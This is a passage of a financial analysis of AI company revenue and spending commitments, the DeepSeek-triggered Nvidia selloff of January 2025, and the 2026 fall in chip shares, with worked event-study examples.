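Usage sales come from customers who pay for the amount of AI they use. The multiplier is 13 because a year contains 13 periods of 28 days. OpenAI's method seems similar. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes it as subscription income combined with a yearly projection from recent usage, but OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini.

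Multiplying 28 days of sales by 13 also multiplies anything unusual about those days. For example, a company with $1 billion of usage sales every 28 days and $500 million of monthly subscriptions would have annualised revenue of $19 billion ($13 billion plus $6 billion). If it released a new model and customers tried it so heavily that usage sales reached $1.5 billion for one period before returning to normal, annualised revenue would jump to $25.5 billion, but the company would record only $19.5 billion over the year.

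The measure can also be far too low when a company is growing fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue had just passed $9 billion in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. The company recorded $33 billion of revenue in the first nine months of the year.

OpenAI's shortfall first appeared in its annualised revenue. On December 4, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the figure had been about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target. The target must therefore have been around $62 billion. The report helped push down AI-related shares that day.

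OpenAI's quarterly accounts will probably look healthier than this. If annualised revenue held steady at $50 billion, the company would take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third, but all of that increase would come from growth before October. Annualised revenue is a less reliable measure than recorded sales, but in this case it showed the slowdown months earlier.

### What each company has promised to buy

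OpenAI has committed to buy about $750 billion of computing. Press accounts disagree about whether the commitments run to 2029 or 2030. *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, gives the more exact date, the end of 2029. If OpenAI paid in equal amounts from the start of 2027, it would owe $250 billion a year through 2029, or just under $190 billion a year through 2030.

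Both figures are several times OpenAI's present revenue. If its sales doubled every year, to $100 billion in 2027, $200 billion in 2028 and $400 billion in 2029, it would take in $700 billion over the three years. That is still less than the commitments and would leave nothing for staff. Missing a target by $12 billion is minor compared with these sums, but two months without growth are much more serious because the plan depends on growth continuing at close to its earlier pace.

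Anthropic has promised to spend even more, about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Its commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between two versions of the prospectus. But Rijo says the total is spread over the next two decades, an average of about $45 billion a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year.

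The average makes Anthropic's position look easier than it is, because its payments probably won't be spread evenly. In the third quarter, the company was already spending on computing at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Its contract with Amazon, for more than $100 billion, lasts ten years, and its contract with SpaceX ends in 2029. Even so, Anthropic has much more time than OpenAI to raise enough revenue to cover its commitments. The two totals may include different kinds of commitments, since Anthropic's covers purchase contracts and leases disclosed in a legal filing, while OpenAI's comes from press reports.

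Anthropic plans to replace its expensive short-term computing with capacity reserved for years ahead. This should improve its margin but make costs harder to cut if sales fall short, as in Amodei's bankruptcy example.

### How each company raises money

Anthropic went public in November 2026, selling about 980 million shares at $83 each and raising $81.3 billion. On November 17, shortly before the sale, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78, which would have raised about $61 billion at the middle of that range. Under those draft terms, Anthropic would issue 97% of the shares as new stock and existing shareholders would sell the rest.

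The buyers got very little control. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a jointly owned company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. Shareholders who want the company to spend less on safety research cannot outvote the founders. They can sell their shares, and a lower share price would make later fundraising more expensive for Anthropic.

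Around the same time, Anthropic raised another $26 billion in a private placement, a sale of shares to selected investors outside the public offering. 中财网 reports that the buyers included Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD. Microsoft sells Anthropic's models to its cloud customers, so it also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's growth.

At the end of September Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit. The two share sales brought the total to about $250 billion, less whatever it spent in October and November.

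Investors paid this much because they expect far larger profits than Anthropic makes now. The flotation valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore. For buyers to earn 10% a year, it would have to be worth $2.4 trillion in five years. If the company were then valued at 20 times yearly profit, it would need to make about $120 billion a year. Its adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was equivalent to $10 billion a year, before tax and share-based pay. By early December the shares had risen about 45%, so anyone who bought then would need profit to grow even faster to earn the same return.

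OpenAI has found it harder to raise money. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that in November the company was seeking investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any stock market listing until 2027. OpenAI later reduced both the valuation and the amount it sought. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that it was still struggling to complete the round, which stood at $20 billion.

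A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, so if most of the $130 billion is cash, it could continue at that rate for almost three years.

But OpenAI plans to spend faster than that. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) relays a Financial Times report on internal projections that OpenAI would use up about $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, compared with $8.5 billion in 2025. Subtracting $45 billion for 2026 leaves $233 billion for 2027 to 2030, roughly $100 billion more than OpenAI has. A $20 billion round would cover a fifth of that gap. The projections also seem to assume that sales keep growing, since the computing commitments alone far exceed $278 billion.

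### If a large customer cannot pay

An AI company running short of money would probably try to change its contracts before it stopped paying. It could ask suppliers to deliver later, or cancel where the contract allows. Even very large contracts can allow this. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for space in two groups of data centres under an agreement that runs until May 2029, but either side can cancel it, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

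The supplier's order book would shrink first, and its revenue would fall only when the cancelled capacity was due to open. If OpenAI cut its $750 billion of commitments by a fifth, for example, its suppliers would lose $150 billion of future sales, or $50 billion a year until the end of 2029. That annual loss is about a sixth of the $310 billion of extra yearly sales that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta need to break even on their 2026 spending, though Oracle and specialist firms such as CoreWeave would bear part of it.

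If construction had not begun, the supplier could cancel its own orders and pass much of the loss on to chipmakers and builders. Anthropic's deal with Google and Broadcom, for example, covers about 3.5 gigawatts of chips to be supplied between 2027 and 2031. A cancellation in 2027 would leave few idle machines, but Broadcom would lose years of expected sales.

A supplier with a finished data centre would need a new tenant. In late 2026 it would probably have found one quickly, because Anthropic was paying extra for computing at short notice and Microsoft said it could not meet demand. If OpenAI's customers had moved to its rivals, those rivals would need more computing to serve them. The outcome would be much worse if businesses were cutting back on AI overall, because every supplier would be looking for tenants at once and rents would fall.

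The damage from a lower rent depends on the owner's debts. A specialist firm might have a data centre that earns $1 billion a year in rent, costs $150 million to run and needs $700 million for loan payments, leaving $150 million to spare. If its tenant leaves and the next one pays 30% less, the firm has $550 million left after running costs and cannot pay its lenders. The lenders might then take over the site and sell it at a loss.

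If a customer couldn't pay, a supplier that had also invested in it, as Amazon has in OpenAI, would lose money on both its sales and its investment. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that Amazon also agreed in April 2026 to invest another $25 billion in Anthropic, $20 billion of it dependent on milestones. If either company got into trouble, Amazon would have a strong reason to accept late payment or invest more. That might give the company time to recover, but it would also hide the problem from Amazon's shareholders for longer.

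### From better models to higher sales

OpenAI's sales grew quickly around the time of GPT-6 Astra and did not grow after GPT-6.2. Revenue averaged about $2.2 billion a month in the second quarter. Annualised revenue of almost $50 billion in September, when Astra was in use, implies about $4.1 billion for that month. Since third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, July and August must have averaged about $3 billion. These estimates suggest that growth was fastest when Astra was available, but they are rough because the September figure may reflect only a few busy weeks.

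Astra was one of several causes. Sales were already rising in July and August. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credits business products and several recent models. OpenAI had also cut prices steeply.

GPT-6.2 cannot be the whole explanation for the slowdown either, because OpenAI released it in November and annualised revenue had been flat since the end of September. People close to the company told the Wall Street Journal that the model's poor reception was partly to blame and that customers had not increased their spending. A model can improve at some tasks without improving at the ones most customers pay for. One early tester disliked GPT-6.2 and recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming, but was very impressed by how well OpenAI's system could operate a computer.

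Customers also compare each new model with its competitors. Google released a well-received model called Neon in late November, and Amazon followed with Ergo, its first open model, in early December. When every company's models improve together, customers get better AI, but no company has an obvious reason to expect more revenue from them.

Competition also lowers prices. Anthropic says price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. A company that cuts its prices by 20% must sell 25% more to keep its revenue level, so revenue can stay flat while customers use more AI.

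Anthropic's figures show that AI capability can bring in a lot of money when customers find a use for it. Its net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning customers from a year earlier had increased their spending roughly ninefold. About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over the previous twelve months.

Yet Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% as it warned of faster progress in AI. The amended prospectus says the company "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, a threshold in its safety policy. Growth of 47% in a quarter is still extremely fast, and Anthropic was growing from a much larger base.

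Two flat months at OpenAI are therefore weak evidence that AI has stopped improving, and better evidence that a company can miss its sales targets while its models keep improving.

OpenAI replies that newer products will bring growth. It told Forlini that its advertising business is "scaling rapidly" and pointed to its Daybreak cybersecurity products. It added that annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that it was still at a very early stage of "realizing the economic potential of this technology".

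Advertising revenue is still small, however. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that it had reached an annualised $1 billion in August, six months after OpenAI began showing adverts in its chatbot. That was about 2% of the company's annualised revenue a month later. Advertising would have to bring in about 13 times as much to close the gap with the November target by itself. Business sales doubled before the flat period began. If advertising and cybersecurity did grow rapidly in October and November, OpenAI's other sales must have fallen, because the total did not change.

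## The fall in Nvidia shares after DeepSeek, January 2025

In January 2025, investors sold many AI-related shares because a Chinese company, DeepSeek, seemed to have found a much cheaper way to build AI. Many of the same shares fell in December 2026, partly because of disappointing sales at OpenAI.

On Monday, January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, from $142.62 to $118.42, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2025). Estimates of the lost market value range from $589 billion, in The Edge Singapore, to $593.7 billion, in California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*. Both are more than twice the previous record for a one-day loss by any company, the $279 billion that Nvidia lost in September 2024.

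Companies that supplied AI data centres with chips, computing or electricity fell furthest.

| Company | Business | Change on January 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra | Electricity | −28% |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity | −21% |
| Nvidia | Chips | −17% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17% |
| Oracle | Cloud computing | −14% |
| AMD | Chips | −6% |
| Alphabet | Advertising, cloud and AI | −4% |
| Microsoft | Software, cloud and AI | −2% |
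| Meta | Advertising and AI | +2% |
| Apple | Phones and computers | +3% |

Most of these figures come from *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025). The Broadcom and AMD figures come from NBC Connecticut, and Oracle's from NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*.

The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies listed in the US, fell about 9%. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5%, but six of its eleven sectors rose, and a version that weights every company equally gained 0.1%. Investors were selling shares in AI suppliers and moving money to other parts of the market.

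Shares in power companies had risen in 2024 because investors expected data centres to need far more electricity. Good (2025), writing for S&P Global, quotes Evercore ISI analysts who judged that the sell-off had effectively wiped out that gain.

### What DeepSeek published, and when

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had bought thousands of AI chips. DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025. It made R1 by training V3 further to reason step by step. Anyone could download both models' weights, the trained numbers that make a model work.

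R1 scored about as well as o1, the best reasoning model that OpenAI then sold to developers. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60.

The training cost that alarmed investors, less than $6 million, was for V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had given this figure about a month before the fall. Nvidia's shares closed at a record high on January 6, after the report came out, so the cost figure alone did not cause the sell-off.

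R1 gave investors new information about price and reasoning ability. Over the weekend before the fall, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. In a Bank of Italy paper, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) finds that market prices moved mainly after adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written days after the fall, Amodei called V3 the real innovation and R1 much less interesting as engineering. He suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because it was the first model to show users its reasoning.

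### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek multiplied the hours its chips spent on training V3 by an assumed rental price:

**2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million**

DeepSeek used H800 chips, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. Almost all the chip-hours went on pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. DeepSeek ran this stage on 2,048 chips for just under two months.

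The figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek stated in the V3 report that it excludes earlier research and experiments, and Epoch AI notes that it also excludes staff and overheads. It is also not what DeepSeek paid for hardware, since the company mostly runs its own data centres and the $2 is an assumed rental price.

*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion, far more than the V3 training run. That run would have used about 4% of the chips. These are outside estimates, and DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading.

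Experiments can cost several times as much as the final run. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the research compute behind V3 cost roughly $25 million to $60 million.

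Some critics suspected DeepSeek of understating even the cost of the final run. Epoch AI found no evidence of this. By a standard rule, a training run takes six calculations per weight in use for each token of training text. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek's chips could have done that in the reported time at about 23% of their top speed, so the reported hours are, if anything, high for a model of this design.

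Later in 2025, DeepSeek published the cost of turning V3 into R1, which was $294,000 according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The details in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) match that sum. Training ran on 512 H800 chips for about 278 hours, and preparing data took another 5,000 chip-hours, all at $2 per chip-hour. The figure leaves out preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips.

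American officials and Nvidia still disagree about which other chips DeepSeek had. In a Reuters report carried by CTV News, the officials said DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s, a more powerful chip that Nvidia could not legally sell to China. Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. A hidden stock of H100s would raise DeepSeek's total spending but would not change the cost calculated for the V3 run.

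Many investors compared the $5.6 million cost of one training run with the billions that American companies were spending on AI overall. Amodei made a closer comparison, with the few tens of millions of dollars it had cost to train Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered a better model than V3.

### The case for selling chip shares

Investors who sold Nvidia shares reasoned that AI companies could now get the same capability from far less compute, so these companies would buy fewer chips and Nvidia's profits would fall.

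V3 needed less compute than similar American models, but Amodei argued that the saving was close to what the industry achieved every year. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also weaker than the American models, a gap he estimated as a factor of two in training cost. By these estimates, V3 would have been on trend if it cost one-eighth as much to train as American models developed a year earlier.

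Amodei had a commercial interest in playing down a rival. But Patel and colleagues also cite estimates of a fourfold yearly gain, and point out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1.

The difference in price between R1 and o1 made the difference in compute look larger than it was. Epoch AI thinks the price difference came mostly from OpenAI's large markup, since DeepSeek was selling R1 at close to what it cost to run.

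The weakest step in the argument was that buyers would need fewer chips. When something becomes cheaper, people often use more of it, sometimes enough to raise total spending. This is the Jevons effect, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

Suppose an AI task uses $10 of chip time and customers buy 100 million tasks a year, paying for $1 billion of chip time. A new method then cuts the cost to $1 a task, and sellers pass the whole saving on to customers because of competition.

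| Tasks bought at the new price | Chip time paid for |
|---|---|
| 500 million (5 times as many) | $500 million |
| 1 billion (10 times as many) | $1 billion |
| 2 billion (20 times as many) | $2 billion |

The need for chips grows only if use rises by a larger factor than the one by which the cost fell. Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the cost falls by a factor of k and e stays constant, then:

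**New chip demand ÷ old chip demand = k^(e − 1)**

If costs fall tenfold, demand for chips halves at an elasticity of 0.7 and doubles at 1.3. In January 2025 both sides were guessing at the elasticity for AI, because nobody knew it.

Companies can also use the savings to train better models. If training becomes ten times more efficient, a company that planned to spend $1 billion on a model can get the same model for $100 million, or it can still spend $1 billion and get one that would previously have cost $10 billion. Amodei expected companies to always choose the better model because more capable AI is so valuable. If so, efficiency gains would not reduce their chip orders.

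The early evidence pointed to higher demand for chips. Patel and colleagues reported within days that DeepSeek's models were already affecting the price of H100s and the newer H200s. Taboga estimates that weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models, rose from about 0.5 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 7.5 trillion a year later. Tokens are a rough guide to chip use, because some models need far less computation per token than others.

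Taboga attributes the continued growth in chip demand to the Jevons effect. That is plausible, but AI also became much more capable over the same period, so customers might have wanted more of it even at the old prices.

Nvidia's profits could still have fallen if more efficient methods had let customers switch to a competitor's chips. DeepSeek's success was poor evidence for that, because DeepSeek had trained both models on Nvidia chips. Patel and colleagues noted that the company had announced partnerships with Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, but had done very little with Huawei's chips.

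Investors could cut Nvidia's share price by 17% without being sure that the sellers' argument was right, although Amodei called the fall "baffling". In the earlier share-price example, lowering the growth forecast from 7% to 6.4% reduces the price by about that much. A one-in-three chance that the shares were worth only half their price would also justify a fall of about 17%.

### Who investors expected to gain

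*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary event study, estimates how far share prices moved around the DeepSeek news, from January 21 to 28, beyond what movements in the wider market would predict. AI developers and their hardware suppliers lost an average of 4.6%. Among other American firms, those that had discussed generative AI on earnings calls gained 1.2% relative to those that had not, or about $200 billion across 733 firms.

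Investors therefore seem to have expected cheaper AI to help the firms that use it at the expense of those that supply it. The estimate may also reflect other news, because the period included the first days of Donald Trump's new presidency and many companies reported results. Zhao tried to rule this out by testing whether shares in firms that had talked about tariffs moved in a similar way, and found no significant effect.

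A later Chinese release suggests that investors in January 2025 were reacting mainly to DeepSeek's claim of low cost. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which was also close to the best American models but was not especially cheap. Taboga finds that Nvidia fell 4.6% around that release, while Zhipu AI (Z.ai) fell 35% and MiniMax 17%. The comparison is only suggestive, because chip shares were already falling for other reasons.

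### Spending, sales and the recovery in the shares

Nvidia's shares rose 8.8% on January 28, according to ClickOrlando (2025). The Japan Times (2025) reported three weeks later that the large technology companies had not cut their spending plans. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet raised their capital spending by two-thirds that year. Quartz also lists plans announced by governments, including the European Commission's plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment and South Korea's plan to buy 10,000 AI chips.

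Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2025 was $44 billion, according to Taboga. Quartz's *Nvidia stock hits a record* reported that the results beat expectations even though American export restrictions had cost the company $2.5 billion in sales to China. A year later, quarterly revenue was $82 billion.

The shares took between three weeks and five months to recover, depending on the measure. On February 18 they briefly traded above their pre-fall price. They then dropped to about $94 in April, amid American trade restrictions and a wider fall in technology stocks. On June 9 they closed at $142.63, one cent above the January 24 close, according to Stocknear's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)*. Leswing's *Nvidia shares hit record* reports a record close of $154.31 later that month. The February recovery is the better guide to how long the DeepSeek scare lasted, because the April fall had other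 causes.

The episode showed that investors agreed little about how much compute a given capability requires. The V3 report had been public for a month, and its cost figure roughly fit a trend AI companies already knew about, yet many investors revised their estimates in a single day. AI progress had not slowed. DeepSeek had roughly matched o1 about four months after OpenAI announced it, and had published much of its method, which other companies could copy.

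## The fall in chip shares, June to December 2026

The fall in chip shares that began in June 2026 was larger than the DeepSeek scare of January 2025, which had one obvious trigger and faded within weeks. The 2026 fall lasted for months and had several possible causes.

On June 22, 2026, the PHLX Semiconductor Index closed at a record 14,634.72, more than twice its level at the end of 2025. By November 30 it had fallen 35.5%, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026). It was still up 33% for the year.

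| Date | Index at close | Compared with the record |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7,083 | |
| June 22 | 14,635 | record |
| End of September | 12,629 | −14% |
| October 30 | 10,689 | −27% |
| November 20 | 8,409 | −43% |
| November 30 | 9,439 | −36% |
| December 4 | 9,362 | −36% |

The index fell most in July, by 20.6%. It rose by at least 8% over August and September, then fell 15.4% in October and 11.7% in November. It had not fallen by more than 10% in each of two consecutive months since the 2008 financial crisis.

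Most of November's movement came on four days. The index lost 12.25% on November 5 and 10.73% on November 20, gained 14.03% on November 23 and lost 7.88% on November 24. It rose about 7% over the month's other 16 trading days.

### How an event study works

After a large fall, journalists look for news that could have caused it, and on most days they can find some. An event study is a stricter test. Researchers use a period of ordinary trading to estimate how a share usually moves with the market. They then subtract the expected movement from the actual one on the day of the news:

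**AR = R − (α + β × M)**

R is the share's return that day and M is the market's. β is the percentage by which the share usually moves when the market moves 1%, and α is the share's average daily return after removing the market's effect. The remainder, AR, is the abnormal return.

The table applies the formula to two days in November, with β set at 2 and α at zero for illustration. On November 5 the whole market fell. On November 12 Nvidia announced the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

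| Share and date | S&P 500 | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, November 5 | −4.4% | −8.8% | −9.3% | −0.5% |
| AMD, November 5 | −4.4% | −8.8% | −17.3% | −8.5% |
| Nvidia, November 12 | −0.35% | −0.7% | −4.3% | −3.6% |
| AMD, November 12 | −0.35% | −0.7% | +5.9% | +6.6% |

Nvidia fell more than twice as far on November 5 as on November 12, but on these assumptions the market's fall accounts for nearly all of the November 5 drop. The November 12 drop was mostly specific to Nvidia. AI companies make up so much of the S&P 500 that subtracting the market's move also removes some of the effect of AI news, so an index without AI companies would be a better benchmark.

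Share prices also move when there is no news, so researchers compare the abnormal return with the share's usual variation. If Nvidia's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 3% a day, a move of 3.6% or more in either direction would happen by chance on nearly one day in four. Researchers usually take a result seriously only if it is at least about twice the standard deviation.

Averaging many similar events gives a clearer answer, because chance movements tend to cancel out. With 16 independent events, the noise in the average is a quarter of the noise in one. An explanation for a single day's fall relies on one observation. Several things usually happened that day, and the journalist chooses among them already knowing which way prices went.

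A big fall is also a poor predictor of what comes next. June 5 was one of the index's four worst days of 2026, according to *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026), but the index set its record 17 days later.

Nobody has published a full event study of these months. The grades below rest on simpler checks of whether the news first came out that day, whether shares in the most exposed companies moved the most, and whether other news explains the moves equally well.

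| Date | Change in the index | News linked to it | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1 and 2 | −6.3% and −5.4% | Investors moved from chipmakers to software | Weak |
| October 30 | More than −7% during trading | Intel's fall; first report about Huang | Weak |
| November 5 | −12.25% | Midterm elections and possible curbs on data centres | Weak to moderate |
| November 20 | −10.7% | Nvidia's lack of a permanent chief executive | Weak |
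| November 23 | +14.0% | Huang's return | Strong for Nvidia, weaker for other chipmakers |
| November 24 | −7.9% | No agreed cause | None |
| December 4 | −6.4% | OpenAI's flat revenue | Moderate |

### The July and October falls

About half of July's fall came in the month's first two trading days. *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026) describes investors selling shares in companies that build AI infrastructure and buying shares in software companies. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, closed at a record on the second day, so investors were not leaving the stock market altogether. But this explanation mostly restates what happened and does not explain why investors changed their minds on July 1.

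Analysts told ABC News that profit-taking was the main cause of the selloff. In mid-July, even after several weeks of falls, the memory-chip maker Micron was still up 209% on the year and its competitor Sandisk 506%, according to ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026). The analysts also mentioned nervousness about the cost of AI, which would grow if interest rates rose.

Interest rates are a poor explanation for the fall in chip shares at the start of July. Constantin writes that a weak jobs report that week made a rate rise look much less likely, which should have helped the shares. By July 17 investors again thought a rise slightly more likely than not, so rates may have contributed later.

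On July 16 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, reported higher profits than analysts expected and said it would spend more on new capacity than it had planned. Its shares still fell by more than 3% the next day. A year earlier investors might have welcomed the extra spending as a sign of demand. The release of Kimi K3 later that month may have added to the fall in chip shares.

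The cause of October's fall is even less settled. Investors were worried about interest rates, and Alphabet's results had disappointed them. Then, on the last trading day of the month, the semiconductor index was down more than 7% at one point and Intel was down 28%, according to headlines listed in *美股半导体板块盘中普遍下跌，费城半导体指数跌4.29%* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻). If the index closed near that level, that day accounted for more than two-fifths of the month's loss.

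The New York Times had published its first story about Huang the day before. The story could have caused the fall on October 30, but not the roughly 9% that the index had probably already lost by then. A story about Nvidia is also an unlikely explanation for Intel's 28% fall.

The VanEck Semiconductor ETF had about 17% of its money in Nvidia in early December, compared with 6% for the iShares Semiconductor ETF. The VanEck fund fell less than the iShares fund in October (14.2% against 17.1%) but more in November (14.0% against 12.3%). Nvidia's shares therefore seem to have done better than other chipmakers' in October and worse in November. The funds differ in other holdings too, but the reversal suggests that the falls in the two months had different causes.

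### The midterm elections and November 5

The index fell more on November 5 than on any day since March 2020, according to International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026). Micron and AMD each lost about 17%, and Lam Research, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, lost 16%.

Most reports blamed the midterm elections held two days earlier. Democrats had won across the country, and some winners wanted to restrict data centres. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) reports that the campaign of Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had called for a pause in approvals until lawmakers adopted protections, and that Amy Acton's campaign in Ohio had backed a conditional moratorium. If states stopped approving data centres, cloud companies would need fewer chips.

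Several of the companies most exposed to such a pause fell sharply. By early afternoon CoreWeave was down 12.5%, and GE Vernova, which supplies power equipment to data centres, was down 7.7%, according to the Associated Press's *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026).

The timing fits the election explanation less well. Investors knew the main results by the morning of November 4, but the S&P 500 rose 1.6% that day. Reporters attributed that rise to the election too, because a divided government seemed less likely to make sweeping changes. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, calls the next day's fall a "delayed selloff". Investors may have needed a day to study what the new governors had promised. But if the election can explain both the rise and the fall, it is a weak explanation for either.

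Reporters also disagreed about which politicians investors feared. Gioino pointed to the governors, while CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) pointed to the change of control in Congress. State governments can delay particular projects fairly soon, whereas a federal law would take longer and probably need the president's signature.

The fall may have had other causes. The Associated Press noted that AI shares had been swinging for months on fears that expensive borrowing would slow construction. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tech Stocks Give Back Post-Election Gains as Chipmakers Fall* (2026) relays a report from the news agency AFP that also cited rising oil prices. Every sector of the S&P 500 was down at midday, including many with little connection to data centres.

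By November 13 the index had regained about 90% of what it lost on November 5, though the governors-elect had not taken office or dropped their proposals. Investors may have decided they had overestimated the danger, or the election may have been only part of the cause of the fall.

### Huang's resignation and return

Huang co-founded Nvidia and had been its only chief executive. On October 29, the New York Times reported that he had had a relationship with a Chinese businesswoman who worked for an Nvidia customer. American officials reportedly believed that she was a spy (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*). On November 8, Nvidia's board said it would investigate, though it still supported him. Three days later, the newspaper reported that he had also had a relationship with an Nvidia executive who worked under him.

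Nvidia announced on November 12 that Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board. Nvidia's statement gave no reason. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over temporarily.

Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 14% that morning but closed only 4.3% lower, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). AMD and Broadcom each rose by more than 5%. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager, told Xinhua that customers would switch to other suppliers if Nvidia's chips stopped being the best, and that "demand for the chips is not going down". This link between news and prices is unusually clear because the news concerned one company and its competitors' shares rose.

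On November 17 Nvidia reported strong quarterly results, and its board ruled out Huang's return. The shares kept falling, and by the morning of November 20 they had lost more than 29% since the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). The article linked that day's wider fall to the search for a new chief executive. But Huang had resigned eight days earlier and the board had ruled out his return three days earlier, so neither event explains why the semiconductor index lost more than 10% that day.

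The board reversed itself over the following weekend, and on November 23 Nvidia announced that the directors had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. They were satisfied with his candour and, after hearing from senior US officials, confident that his return posed no national security risk. The investigation would continue. The decision must have surprised many investors, because it came six days after the board had ruled out his return (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*).

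Nvidia's shares rose 31% on November 23, adding nearly $1 trillion to its market value, according to headlines in 每日经济新闻. DeepSeek's rise had earlier cut the company's market value by about $590 billion in a day. Without the November 23 gain, Nvidia's shares would have fallen about 43% for the month instead of 25%.

Huang's return convincingly explains Nvidia's rise, but it explains the semiconductor index's rise less well. The iShares fund, with about 6% of its money in Nvidia, gained 13.6%, and Nvidia's rise can account for only about two points of that. The fund's other holdings must have gained about 12% on average. If AMD and Broadcom had risen on November 12 because investors expected them to take business from Nvidia, Huang's return should have hurt them. Investors may have come to see the crisis as a threat to the whole industry, or they may have bought other chip shares because prices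 had fallen so far.

The index lost about 64% of its gain the next day. Ehsan found only two earlier cases since 1994 in which it rose at least 10% one day and fell at least 7% the next: in March 2020, early in the pandemic, and in April 2025, when President Trump paused most of his new tariffs. Shares in Analog Devices fell 17% on November 24 after the company reported record results and forecast a lower profit margin, but it is too small a part of the industry to explain the wider fall.

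Shares were still falling at midday on November 25, when the Associated Press's *AI rout drags Wall Street lower as S&P 500 slumps* (2026) described a deepening AI sell-off and high inflation. By the close on November 27, the semiconductor index was 4% above its November 24 level.

### OpenAI's revenue and December 4

The index rose 3.9% to just above 10,000 on December 3, then fell 6.4% the next day. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat and almost 20% below its target. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) points out that chipmakers depend on such revenue because it helps pay for data centres.

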